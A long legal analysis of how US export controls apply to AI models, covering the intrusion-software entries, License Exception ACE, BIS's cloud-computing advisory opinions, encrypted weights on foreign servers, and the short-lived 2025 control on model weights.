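BIS adopted the amended entries in October 2021. They took effect on March 7, 2022, after a delay, and BIS revised the accompanying licence exception that May. Besides an entry for equipment, 4A005, three provisions matter for AI:

- ECCN 4D004 covers software "specially designed" or modified for any of three jobs: the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. Base's *ECCN 4D004*, an online reference copy of the entry, gives the same wording.
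- ECCN 4E001.a covers technology, "according to the General Technology Note", for developing, producing or using certain listed computer equipment and software, including anything in 4A005 or 4D004.
- ECCN 4E001.c covers "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software.

None of these controls covers a finished exploit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that an unpublished, ready-to-run exploit that counts as intrusion software is EAR99, although the State Department may control military exploits as arms. Some intrusion software also delivers or directs other intrusion software. BIS still treats it as intrusion software, so 4D004 does not cover it either.

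If a hacking tool contains working encryption or code-breaking functions listed in the older encryption entries, those entries apply to it instead of 4D004. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that many commercial penetration-testing products fall under those entries.

License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) removes most of the licensing burden that the 2015 proposal would have created. It lets companies export the listed items, including technology, to most of the world without applying for a licence, subject to the following limits:

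- No exports may go to the most heavily sanctioned countries (Country Groups E:1 and E:2).
- Government bodies of countries in any part of Country Group D, which includes China, are generally ineligible, and so is anyone acting for them. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan get narrow exceptions, for instance for their national incident-response teams.
- Private customers located in D:1 or D:5 countries, again including China, are eligible only in certain cases. They may be American subsidiaries, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or they may need the item for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
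- No exporter may use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against an information system without its owner's authorisation.

The limit on private customers does not apply to deemed exports. An American security firm can therefore share this technology with a Chinese engineer in its own office, provided the engineer is not acting for a government and nobody plans an unauthorised attack.

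One commenter warned that the limit on people acting for governments would discourage work with foreign researchers and "bug bounty" hunters, who find flaws for a reward, because a company would have to check each person's affiliations before talking to them. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the limit. According to the Federal Register, BIS also closed a loophole that would have let an exporter add encryption to a hacking tool, move it into the encryption entries and use their more generous exception. It did so by adding the same bar on unauthorised attacks to that exception.

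BIS expected the whole rule to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year, about 50 of them for the new intrusion-software entries, at a total cost of $2,520. A commenter called the figure a gross underestimate. The $2,520 covers only the time exporters spend filling in the forms, at half an hour each. It leaves out the harder work of deciding whether a product falls under the entries, which would be most of the cost for an AI developer.

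### Three AI products and the "specially designed" test

A model can fall under 4D004 only if it is software. If the weights are technology, as Rozenshtein and others argue, 4D004 does not cover them. But developers usually ship weights with the program that runs them, and BIS might treat the package as software.

The developer must then ask whether the software is "specially designed", for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a two-stage test. The first stage catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions in the list entry. It also catches software for use in or with a listed commodity. According to the BIS *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, the second criterion is the usual one for software. It suits 4D004 less well, because that entry describes software by what it does rather than by the machine it is used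 with.

The second stage releases some of the items caught at the first. An item is released if, for example, the government has formally ruled that it is EAR99, it matches an ordinary product in function and performance, or its makers developed it for general purposes.

BIS illustrates "peculiarly responsible" with a garage-door opener. One list entry covers devices for setting off explosives by electrical means. Someone could connect a garage-door opener to a charge, because it sends a coded signal that makes another device act, but it isn't specially designed for that purpose because it has a short range and simple coding. A device with longer range, interference-proof coding and signals specific to blasting caps would count as specially designed.

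A general model that can find and exploit flaws probably escapes control. Its developer can argue that a broad ability to read and write code is not *peculiarly* responsible for anything, though that argument is weaker if the developer trained the model on exploitation tasks to raise its score. The garage-door opener example does not help the developer, because the opener does the controlled job badly, while a strong model may write working exploits as well as a specialised tool does. Showing that the same skill helps with ordinary programming is not enough either, because BIS says that several products may share the properties in question.

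The release for general-purpose software gives the developer a better defence. It covers software developed without knowledge that it would be used with a particular commodity or type of commodity, such as a fighter jet or a machine tool. Because the test concerns the commodity and not customers' purposes, the release can still apply when a developer is nearly certain that some customers will ask for exploits. The developer must prove its case with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans and contracts. These should be easy to find for a model built and sold to write, program and answer questions. A plan to sell a special edition to teams that carry out attacks would make the case harder to prove. A developer that wants certainty can ask for a formal ruling.

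*A model fine-tuned only for exploitation.* Suppose a company trains a general model further, solely to make it write exploits. Of the three models, this one's control status is the most likely to depend on how BIS classifies weights. If weights are software, 4D004 probably covers the model, because the extra training gave it the ability that the entry describes and the company can hardly call the result general-purpose. The model may have the same architecture as its parent, but the release for matching products also requires the same performance, which the company trained the model to change. Even if the company qualified for a release, the entry could still cover the model as software "modified" for these tasks, because the releases only decide what is "specially designed".

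A model fine-tuned to find flaws and suggest repairs is less likely to be controlled, because it generates no intrusion software and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not control information about the discovery of a vulnerability. However, many developers will want their model to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Such a model generates intrusion software, whatever the developer's motives.

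An agent framework is the program around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. It consists of ordinary computer instructions, so it is clearly software. If its makers built it to send exploits to target machines and direct them once they arrive, it fits 4D004 closely. BIS says that much penetration-testing software is specially designed for those jobs. A framework that can run any tool, and that its makers sell for booking travel or testing websites, falls outside 4D004 for the same reason as the general model.

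A company could therefore split its product, treating the framework as a listed item and exporting the general model that supplies most of the skill as EAR99. An agent that works from inside the target machine and hides from its defences may itself be intrusion software, which BIS leaves off the list even when it also directs other intrusion software.

If BIS classified the weights as technology, the "specially designed" test would not apply. BIS would instead ask under 4E001.c whether the weights are information necessary for developing intrusion software. The developer of a general model has a good argument that they are not, since people wrote such software for decades before these models existed. That argument is weaker for a model whose only use is to write exploits.

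Even a listed product would often need no licence. Its developer could sell it under ACE to a private security firm in London, though not to a Chinese ministry, and the EAR would not cover it if the developer published it. Keeping the product on a server in the United States may also avoid the need for a licence. BIS told a consultant that running penetration-testing software from a US server for overseas clients is not an export. But the consultant was operating the tool himself, so the answer does not directly cover a foreign customer who operates one through an API.

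### Whether a single reply can be controlled technology

The other approach is to consider what the model writes rather than the model itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) theorizes that a model's reply can itself be technology, and applies this theory to hacking. The EAR cover equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, so a reply that supplies "information necessary" to develop or use such equipment or software is arguably technology.

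How much the theory covers depends on the difference between "necessary" and "required". Under the EAR, information that is *necessary* for some item is technology, but most list entries control only the *required* part, as in the 400 MHz example. Mayer Brown says that the statute defines technology with the word "necessary" while the EAR use "required". That is not quite right, because the EAR's own definition of technology also says "information necessary".

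Someone writing a delivery tool might need to know how operating systems manage files. A lesson on that subject would still not be "required" for the tool in the legal sense, because programmers need the same knowledge for thousands of harmless products. A reply containing the lesson should therefore need no licence under 4E001.a, which refers to the General Technology Note.

The text of 4E001.c is less clear. The 2015 draft covered technology "required" for the development of intrusion software. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted in 2021 omits that word and does not refer to the General Technology Note. Read literally, it covers anything necessary for that development, which could include an introductory programming course. BIS states in a note to its definition of technology that the General Technology Note and the control list define what is controlled,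 and its *Emerging Technologies* also presents the definition and the General Technology Note together. A developer could therefore argue that the narrower "required" test still applies. But that test refers to "controlled" performance levels and functions, and intrusion software is not a controlled item, so it is hard to say what the test would measure. BIS's guidance excludes general information about threats and flaws from the control. A court would probably do the same, since the literal reading leads to absurd results.

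The table applies the entries to four replies a model might give a foreign user, assuming the provider's reply counts as an export.

| What the reply contains | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A report that a named product has a flaw | Outside the intrusion-software entries |
| A finished exploit that counts as intrusion software | EAR99, because no dual-use entry covers it |
| Detailed, unpublished guidance on developing a new exploit | Possibly 4E001.c, unless it is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
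| A program built to deliver exploits or direct them | 4D004, as software and not as technology |

The theory therefore works best for an explanation and worst for a finished exploit, although an attacker in a hurry would much rather have the exploit. This is a serious weakness in using the present entries against models that write exploits. When Wassenaar's members left exploits off the list, writing one took a skilled person a lot of work, so they could reasonably concentrate on the tools and the know-how. A model that writes an exploit on request gives its user the exploit without the know-how. BIS could list some exploits, but it would then face the researchers' objections again.

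The Harvard Law Review essay objects specifically to using the theory to defend the June order. Commerce's letter named two models but did not mention individual outputs or say which controlled items those outputs would help anyone develop. Mayer Brown also notes the second omission. Commerce could have filled that gap by citing the intrusion-software entries, but it did not. The essay adds that outputs do not exist until someone asks for them, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

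This last objection works against the claim that opening an account already releases every reply the model might one day give, but it is weaker against a licence requirement for the replies themselves. Export licences regularly cover things that nobody has made yet, and BIS could require one before a provider sends a foreign user a defined kind of technical guidance. The provider would then need a way to recognise and block that guidance. Filtering also matters to a ban on all foreign access, which Rozenshtein thinks would need a preventive justification, namely that the company's filters cannot reliably block the dangerous replies. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters could.

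License Exception ACE limits the theory further. If a reply did fall under 4E001.c, the provider could still send it to a private user in Paris without a licence, but generally not to a Chinese government laboratory. For a private user in Shanghai, the provider would have to know what kind of organisation the user worked for or why the user wanted the information, and most providers don't. The exception's bar on unauthorised attacks applies everywhere, and a single conversation may be enough to trigger it. If a user in Paris says he wants to break into his employer's network without permission, the provider has reason to know how he will use the answer and can no longer rely on ACE to send him controlled guidance.

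## The cloud-computing advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014

A control-list entry affects a company that hosts a model only if serving a foreign customer counts as an export. BIS first dealt with that question for cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a provider's computers over the internet. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it wrote three letters, called advisory opinions, about rented computing capacity, a provider's foreign staff, and software that customers use without downloading. BIS wrote them years before anyone sold access to a chatbot, but companies that sell hosted software still rely on them.

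### Renting out computing capacity

The first request came from an unnamed cloud provider, according to *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), a client alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The provider told BIS in late 2008 that its customers stored data or ran predetermined programs on data they supplied. Customers had to download some software to connect, but it was generally open source. The provider could not see which application a customer was running.

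In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The regulations control items, and renting time on a chip in the United States to someone abroad does not move the chip.

The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS made one qualification, that a provider should consider a user's location if it knows the user will take part in certain missile work. Even then, the provider need not ask about citizenship, because the missile rule covers activities in or by listed countries, not activities by their citizens living elsewhere.

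BIS also considered who exports the data that a customer stores or produces on the rented machines. Under the EAR, an exporter was a person in the United States with the authority to decide to send an item abroad, and that authority belonged to a party receiving the "primary benefit" of the transaction. BIS reasoned that a customer who takes data out of the system gets the primary benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But a customer outside the United States does not meet the definition of an exporter either.

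Lawyers have tended to simplify this part of the letter. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, write that in BIS's view only the cloud user could be the exporter. That is a fair summary when the customer is American. Nixon Peabody gives the example of an American company that puts controlled technical data on a US cloud, from which someone in India downloads it; the government would probably hold the American company responsible. When the customer is foreign, however, the letter describes an export but leaves no one as the exporter. This would happen if a foreign firm trained a model on rented chips in Virginia and downloaded the weights, since on this reasoning the cloud company would not be the exporter.

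The remaining question concerned License Exception APP, which lets companies send certain computers abroad without applying for a licence. Its conditions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers, even remotely. BIS said the bar still applied to any single machine whose users the provider could identify, but not to a cloud that spreads work over many machines so nobody can tell who is using which. So even in 2009 BIS could restrict remote use by attaching a condition to the export of the hardware. It took a similar approach in its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips.

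### Foreign administrators who can see customers' data

An American company normally has to consider the deemed export rule before a foreign employee in the United States sees controlled technology. Cloud providers employ many foreign administrators, who may come across such technology in customers' files. In January 2011 BIS said that providers did not need deemed export licences for these administrators. Villasenor (2011), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is not an "exporter" and so does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors or screens technology that customers have put on the system.

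The lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that the word "deemed" is meant to cover people who are not exporters in the ordinary sense but let foreign nationals see controlled technology. This seems right, because the deemed export rule depends on whether somebody has released technology to a foreign person, but BIS based its answer on who had the authority to send items out of the country.

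The answer also left customers at risk of liability. Villasenor points out that the administrator may now hold controlled technology, and that only the customer can be responsible for the export, because BIS has excused the provider and the administrator cannot have exported anything to himself. Yet customers seldom know who maintains the servers. Braverman and Wong warn that the agencies essentially enforce the rules on a strict-liability basis, so a customer's ignorance may reduce the penalty but is generally no defence. A customer can make the provider promise to use only American staff, but Nixon Peabody notes that the government would still consider the customer responsible.

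AI companies should be careful about relying on this letter for their own staff. Braverman and Wong note that BIS did not address foreign employees other than IT administrators. More importantly, the letter concerns customers' technology. If weights count as technology, a foreign engineer who works on an AI company's weights sees the company's own technology, and the company cannot argue that someone else put it there.

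### Using software without downloading it

In September 2014 someone asked BIS about "cloud-based storefronts", where the customer uses all the functions of a program on a server instead of downloading and running it, as in a traditional app store. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server and can edit pictures exactly as if the program were on his own hard drive.

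The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) held that "there is no export of software" when a foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes the data and sends back the result. The program itself stays on the server. Querying a hosted AI model works in much the same way.

The applicant had also asked about government customers and certain restricted encryption products. BIS applies stricter rules when governments outside a favoured group of countries want to obtain such products. But it said there was no basis for requiring a licence if those governments used the software on a server in the United States. A foreign ministry could therefore make full use of a program that it might need a licence to download.

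BIS then dealt with servers abroad. Under the licence exception for encryption, a provider could send encryption software that BIS had already classified to a non-government recipient in most countries and set up a storefront there. If a foreign government then used the software on the foreign server, that would not be a reexport. BIS thus treated copying software to a foreign server as an export, but not using the copy remotely. By the same reasoning, if model weights are an item, an American company exports them when it copies them to a data centre in Ireland, but not again each time the data centre answers a user in Paris.

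BIS made one important reservation in the letter, that there "may be export of technology in this context", but did not say what technology it meant. It may have been referring to the manuals and technical support it had discussed in 2009. It may also have meant the results the server returns, since an engineering program could return the design of a controlled part. The second reading would give some support to Rozenshtein's argument that a model's reply can itself be technology.

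### What legal weight the opinions carry

Anyone may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to a planned transaction. Under section 748.3, BIS limits its advisory opinions to its own interpretation of the EAR. If BIS tells a company that it is likely to grant a licence, it is not bound to do so. The section also does not require BIS to keep to its interpretation of the rules.

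Each of the three letters answered one applicant. BIS ended the 2009 letter by warning that "any deviation from the factual circumstances" might lead to different obligations. Unlike the 2009 provider, an AI company supplies the program as well as the machine, can usually read the prompts, and runs a model that may give customers information they did not put in. The 2014 letter fits AI companies better because it concerned a program that the customer did not supply, though BIS still described the customer as sending in data and getting the same data back in processed form. In June 2026, a dispute arose over whether the letters cover the most advanced models.

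The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the only agency that decides whether something is subject to the EAR, but under section 734.6 it cannot settle what other regimes require. The Treasury can still prohibit a service under sanctions law. The State Department has its own definition of an export for arms and related technical data, and Nixon Peabody describes that definition as broader. An informal letter does not bind a court either, although judges may give some weight to an agency's long-standing reading of its own rules.

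BIS can also change its interpretations. Its public list, *Advisory Opinions*, includes a 2007 letter on employees' access to controlled technology, with a note that the letter replaces guidance from the year before. BIS would have a harder time punishing a company for actions taken under the old interpretation, since the company could argue that it had no fair warning.

BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, after all three letters, but it still defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" out of the country, wording that Schoorl (2012), in *Clicking the “Export” Button*, quoted from the older text. The 2016 revision also listed activities that are not exports. BIS did not include the remote use of software in that list, so the rule that most helps hosted services still rests on the letters rather than on a regulation.

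Companies have nonetheless treated the letters as settled policy. When the third appeared, DeButts (2014) wrote that it completed the guidance on how providers could serve customers abroad without export authorisation. Mayer Brown described the three in June 2026 as "widely relied upon across industry" and noted that BIS still had them on its website. The letters also appeared as the cloud business was growing. Villasenor cites a 2011 forecast by the research firm Forrester that the cloud market would grow from $40 billion that year to more than $240 billion in 2020. Because BIS publishes only the opinions it thinks may interest the public, other companies can reasonably plan around them, even if the letters give them no firm legal right.

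### What the opinions leave under control

The letters exempt only the service, so the exemption does not cover items the provider gives to customers. In 2009 BIS gave the example of a provider that sends customers software to help them connect. The provider has made an export unless the software is public, in which case it is outside the EAR. Giving a customer non-public manuals, plans or consulting advice on how to use the system is also an export. Most such material would need no licence for most destinations, but the provider has to check.

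The 2009 letter discusses one of the rules that apply to services as well as items, the section 744.6 rule against Americans supporting weapons projects. Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. A provider that knows a customer is using its servers to design a nerve agent therefore needs a licence, even if it only rents out computers. The rule applies only if the provider has such knowledge, and the provider in 2009 had said that it could not see what its customers ran. An AI company that reviews prompts for signs of weapons work will sometimes have that knowledge.

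In 2025 BIS also warned in guidance that giving customers access to advanced chips to train AI models could enable military-intelligence or weapons uses in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and could require a licence under its end-use rules, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The firm adds that BIS had not historically regulated remote access alone broadly.

The Entity List is a less certain obstacle because it restricts the supply of items. Under the reasoning of the 2014 letter, a listed company that only uses software on an American server has not received the software, so the listing does not clearly apply. Sanctions can fill part of this gap. In 2009 BIS reminded the applicant that it might need a Treasury licence to serve certain people or places, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services.

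### Encrypted weights on foreign servers

None of the three letters explained what American customers should do about data that a provider moves abroad. Schoorl described a chemical company that stores formulas for dual-use chemicals with a cloud provider. If the provider kept them on a server in Mexico, the company would be making an export that required a licence, probably without knowing it, and would risk a fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Schoorl thought the licence requirement did little for security, because a file on a Russian server is no easier for Russians to reach than the same file elsewhere. He proposed a new licence exception for data that companies store abroad but use at home.

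BIS went further in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which took effect that September. It decided that sending, taking or storing encrypted technology or software is not an export at all if the sender meets the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*:

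- The government has not classified the data as secret.
- The data is under end-to-end encryption, which means that it stays unreadable from the sender (or the sender's own secure network in the same country) to the intended recipient (or the recipient's).
- The encryption meets a federal standard known as FIPS 140-2, or is at least equally effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in a Country Group D:5 country. Data that merely passes through one on the internet does not count.

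The sender also must not give a third party the means of decrypting the data. The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so a company can send files to itself. Giving a foreign administrator access to only the encrypted version is not a release, which solves much of the problem that the 2011 letter left with customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies can now store controlled software and technology on cloud servers in most countries without the storage counting as an export.

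An American AI company can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Singapore without making an export, provided it holds the keys. It would lose the exclusion if it gave the keys to the cloud company that owns the server, or if it stored the backup in a data centre in Shanghai, however strong the encryption.

Running the model in Singapore is harder to fit within the exclusion, because chips ordinarily need the weights in readable form. The company could argue that it is both sender and recipient, and that its servers decrypt the weights only inside its own secure network. This argument is strongest if no foreign employee can reach the decrypted files. If local engineers can read them, the company has probably released them to foreign persons, and the exclusion in section 734.18 does not cover that release. BIS also assumed in 2014 that a working copy of a program on a foreign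 server was an export, although the encryption rule did not yet exist. A cautious company would treat the working copy as an export and check whether it needs a licence. It ordinarily would not need one for Singapore, because no list entry for weights is in force.

A company might instead try to keep only part of the model abroad. Villasenor imagined a controlled encryption program in three modules, with only the first running overseas. He thought one could argue that there was no violation if that module only cuts data into blocks, as hundreds of uncontrolled programs do. Developers already split large models across many chips, and half the layers of a model are useless without the rest. But the argument is weaker for weights, because those layers are specific to the model, while cutting data into blocks is not specific to encryption.

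Encryption helps less when people send controlled information to a hosted model, because the provider has to decrypt a prompt to answer it. So an American engineer who pastes a controlled design into a chatbot still needs to know where the provider's servers are and which of its employees can read the logs.

### A customer in Singapore

Suppose an American company keeps its model in Virginia and sells three services to an engineering firm in Singapore: a chatbot, an API, and fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model further on the firm's examples.

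The firm's staff use the *chatbot* in a web browser. Under the reasoning of the 2014 letter, the company exports no software, because the model stays in Virginia and only text comes back. Under the 2009 letter, the company doesn't have to ask whether one of the engineers is Chinese, though it must still comply with sanctions and the weapons rules. A reply could be an export of technology if it contained controlled information. If the engineers install a phone app, the company sends them software, but none of the model's weights. An app that anyone may download is generally published and therefore outside the EAR, subject to some special rules on encryption.

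With the *API*, the firm's own programs send the prompts. The legal analysis is the same, and the public instructions and open-source code that developers use to connect don't create an export-control problem. The analysis changes if an American engineer sends the firm an unpublished document about the model's design to help it get better results, since that may be an export of technology. It changes more clearly if the firm complains about delays and the company sends it a smaller model to run on the firm's own machines. The company is then transmitting weights to a foreign customer and can't rely on the letters.

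The company could reduce the delays without giving the firm anything by running its own copy of the model in a Singapore data centre. Any export would then happen when the company sent the weights there, not when the firm used them. The company might also face the licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, which took effect in November 2026 and excludes qualifying American-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

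*Fine-tuning* produces a new file when the company trains the model in Virginia on examples the firm uploads. The file contains either a complete new set of weights or an "adapter", a much smaller set that works only with the original model. The 2014 reasoning still applies as long as the company keeps the file and the firm uses it through the API. If the firm downloads the file, that is a transmission out of the United States.

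The company might reply that under the 2009 letter the customer, not the provider, exports data that results from using the service. That argument is reasonable for an adapter, whose content comes largely from the firm's examples, but weak for the complete weights, because the company created most of their content before the firm became a customer and profits from supplying them. Today either file could probably go to Singapore without a licence, but the company would first have to check the firm against the Entity List and the export end-use rules.

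## The January 2025 control on model weights and its removal

For 22 months the Commerce Control List contained an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. BIS created it in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which took effect a week before President Biden left office. Most of that rule dealt with exports of advanced chips. The part on weights was short, and BIS never enforced it. ECCN 4E091 is still the only entry BIS has written for weights, so anyone drafting another will probably begin with its text.

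### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 applied to the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined parameters as any value that a model learns during training. The entry did not cover a model's architecture or the code that runs it. BIS reasoned that a hostile government could often read about or reconstruct these, but would get only meaningless output without the weights, and would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own.

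An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. Developers had to count the operations used in pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data) and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean the data.

BIS showed how to count training operations using a simple model, a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies by each weight once and adds up the results, which takes about 2N operations. Working backwards to find how to adjust each weight takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations for each piece of data, or 6ND for D pieces.

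The same formula gives a good estimate for a large language model, where D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Llama 3.1, which Meta released as an open-weight model in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size.

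Two models with the same number of weights can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights to process each token, and only those weights add to the operation count. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on 30 trillion tokens. If the model uses every weight for every token, training takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations and the entry covers it. If it uses 50 billion weights per token, training takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

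BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on data written by a large one. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. For example, if a company used a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to write most of the training data for a small model trained with 10^24, the small model's weights also needed a licence.

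The provision applied no matter who owned the model that generated the data. A rival that distilled a closed American model would therefore have had to add that model's training operations to its own, and it probably could not have found out how many there were. The provision may also have affected developers that train a model on its own attempts at solving problems, because those attempts are unpublished data and BIS treated earlier versions of a model as the same data-generating model.

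### Open weights and the models behind them

BIS excluded published weights from the entry, citing both its general rule on publication and policy reasons. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights did more good than harm "for now", because small companies could build products such as translation tools on them and independent researchers could study their risks.

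The exclusion also protected some people who trained an open model further and kept the result private. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. If a company took an open model that had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train and used another 2.4 × 10^25 to train it further, the total would exceed 10^26, but the entry would not have covered the new weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule gave the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, which seems to be a mistake, since the entry itself gave 2.5 × 10^25. The entry was also unclear about whose training operations the 25 per cent referred to.

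The control also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one. BIS explained that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a weaker closed model when a stronger open one was free. The effective threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 whenever anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, released a better open model.

The wording of this exemption did not quite match its purpose. BIS compared training operations instead of the models' abilities. It exempted any closed model that had taken fewer operations to train than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model. A company with methods better than any published could therefore have trained a closed model stronger than every open one and still claimed the exemption. BIS itself believed that such secret improvements were one reason closed models were ahead.

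BIS added that the exempt number should not fall as methods improved, to give companies some certainty. A developer could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

### Who could receive the weights

Sending controlled weights to any foreign country, even Canada or Britain, required a licence. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulations in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS would by default refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside a favoured group of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. In its introduction, BIS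 wrote in one place that it would refuse every application by default and in another that it would approve those for favoured destinations, but the regulation itself set a presumption of denial only for recipients from outside the group.

Companies from the favoured group would rarely have needed to apply for a licence, because they could have used a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). They could have held the weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. An American company could therefore have run its model in Brazil or Poland, but a Brazilian or Polish company could not have used the exception to obtain the same weights.

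To use AIA, a company had to store the weights in a facility that met demanding security standards, which BIS planned to apply from January 2026. AGORA's copy of the regulations includes these conditions:

- The data centre had to meet a security standard that American agencies require of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside auditor confirming this every year.
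- The server area could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
- Staff with unescorted access had to undergo vetting, and nobody who had worked for the government, intelligence services or armed forces of an arms-embargoed country was eligible.

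The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. If someone could use an interface to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict the interface to a narrow, well-defined API and protect it against attempts to copy the model. A two-terabyte file would take six months to leak at about 127 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 English words, a second. A service with many thousands of users could easily exceed that rate, so it would have had to use a narrow API, as commercial chatbots generally do already.

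BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some foreign models through a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated a data centre as a plant that produces weights, and the chips as major components of that plant. If the chips were advanced and subject to the EAR, any weights above the threshold produced there were also subject to the EAR. Many advanced chips made in Taiwan are subject to the EAR because their makers use American technology, so the rule would have covered foreign models above the threshold that were trained on those chips. Their weights would have remained subject to the EAR even after further training on other chips.

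A French laboratory that had trained a closed model above the threshold in France on such chips could have used licence exception AIA to store a copy in its own secure data centre in Brazil. But to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank, it would have needed a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would have presumed against granting one. BIS argued that a dangerous model was equally dangerous wherever it was trained.

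### Red flag 28 and foreign customers of American clouds

The reasoning of the 2009 advisory opinion implies that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a foreign customer trains a model on rented chips and downloads the weights. BIS left that opinion in place and instead added red flag 28 to its list of warning signs that exporters should look into.

The warning applied when a provider helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a company headquartered outside the favoured group. Because weights are easy to send, BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would export them without a licence and that the provider would have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply for one.

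BIS was especially concerned about American subsidiaries of foreign companies. A subsidiary in Texas could rent the chips and receive the weights without anything leaving the country, then send the weights to its parent company. Red flag 28 would have made it risky for a cloud provider to ignore this possibility. But the red flag depended on the provider knowing that the customer was training a model of that size, and a customer who divided the work among several providers might have hidden the model's size from all of them.

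### Hosted access stayed open

None of these provisions restricted foreign users who only sent prompts. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that people around the world would continue to use even the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". The licence requirement depended on where the weights were and who received them. If the weights stayed in Virginia, the provider did not need a licence under 4E091 to let a user in Paris or Shanghai query the model.

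BIS deliberately controlled the weights but not API access, because it thought this would let people abroad benefit from AI without letting them remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a chemical weapon, and anyone who holds the weights can undo that training more easily than someone who can only send prompts. BIS also recognised that American companies might need to keep copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well, which is one reason it created AIA.

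BIS nonetheless considered that API access to AI models might later be restricted. Its conditions for data centres seeking advance approval to import many chips did not prohibit such access. In AGORA's copy, access would become prohibited only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources". BIS did not explain what law it would use to prohibit access. The rule therefore shows that BIS distinguished weights from access in 2025 and chose to license only the weights, but not whether it thought it had the power to license access.

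### Why "technology" and not "software"?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason in the rule's introduction for classifying weights as technology. Its description of AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations" seems to contradict that choice. But BIS also distinguished the code that developers write from the numerical values that training adjusts, which supports the argument that weights are information for using the program.

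The classification was still unusual because most technology entries name a listed product that the technology is for, such as a chip. 4E091 named none, and BIS did not list the program that runs the weights. Entry 4E001.c was a precedent, since it controls technology for developing intrusion software even though the software itself is not listed. A company could have argued that the weights did not belong in an E entry because they did not meet the general definition of technology. It would probably have lost, because BIS had written both provisions and courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one when they conflict.

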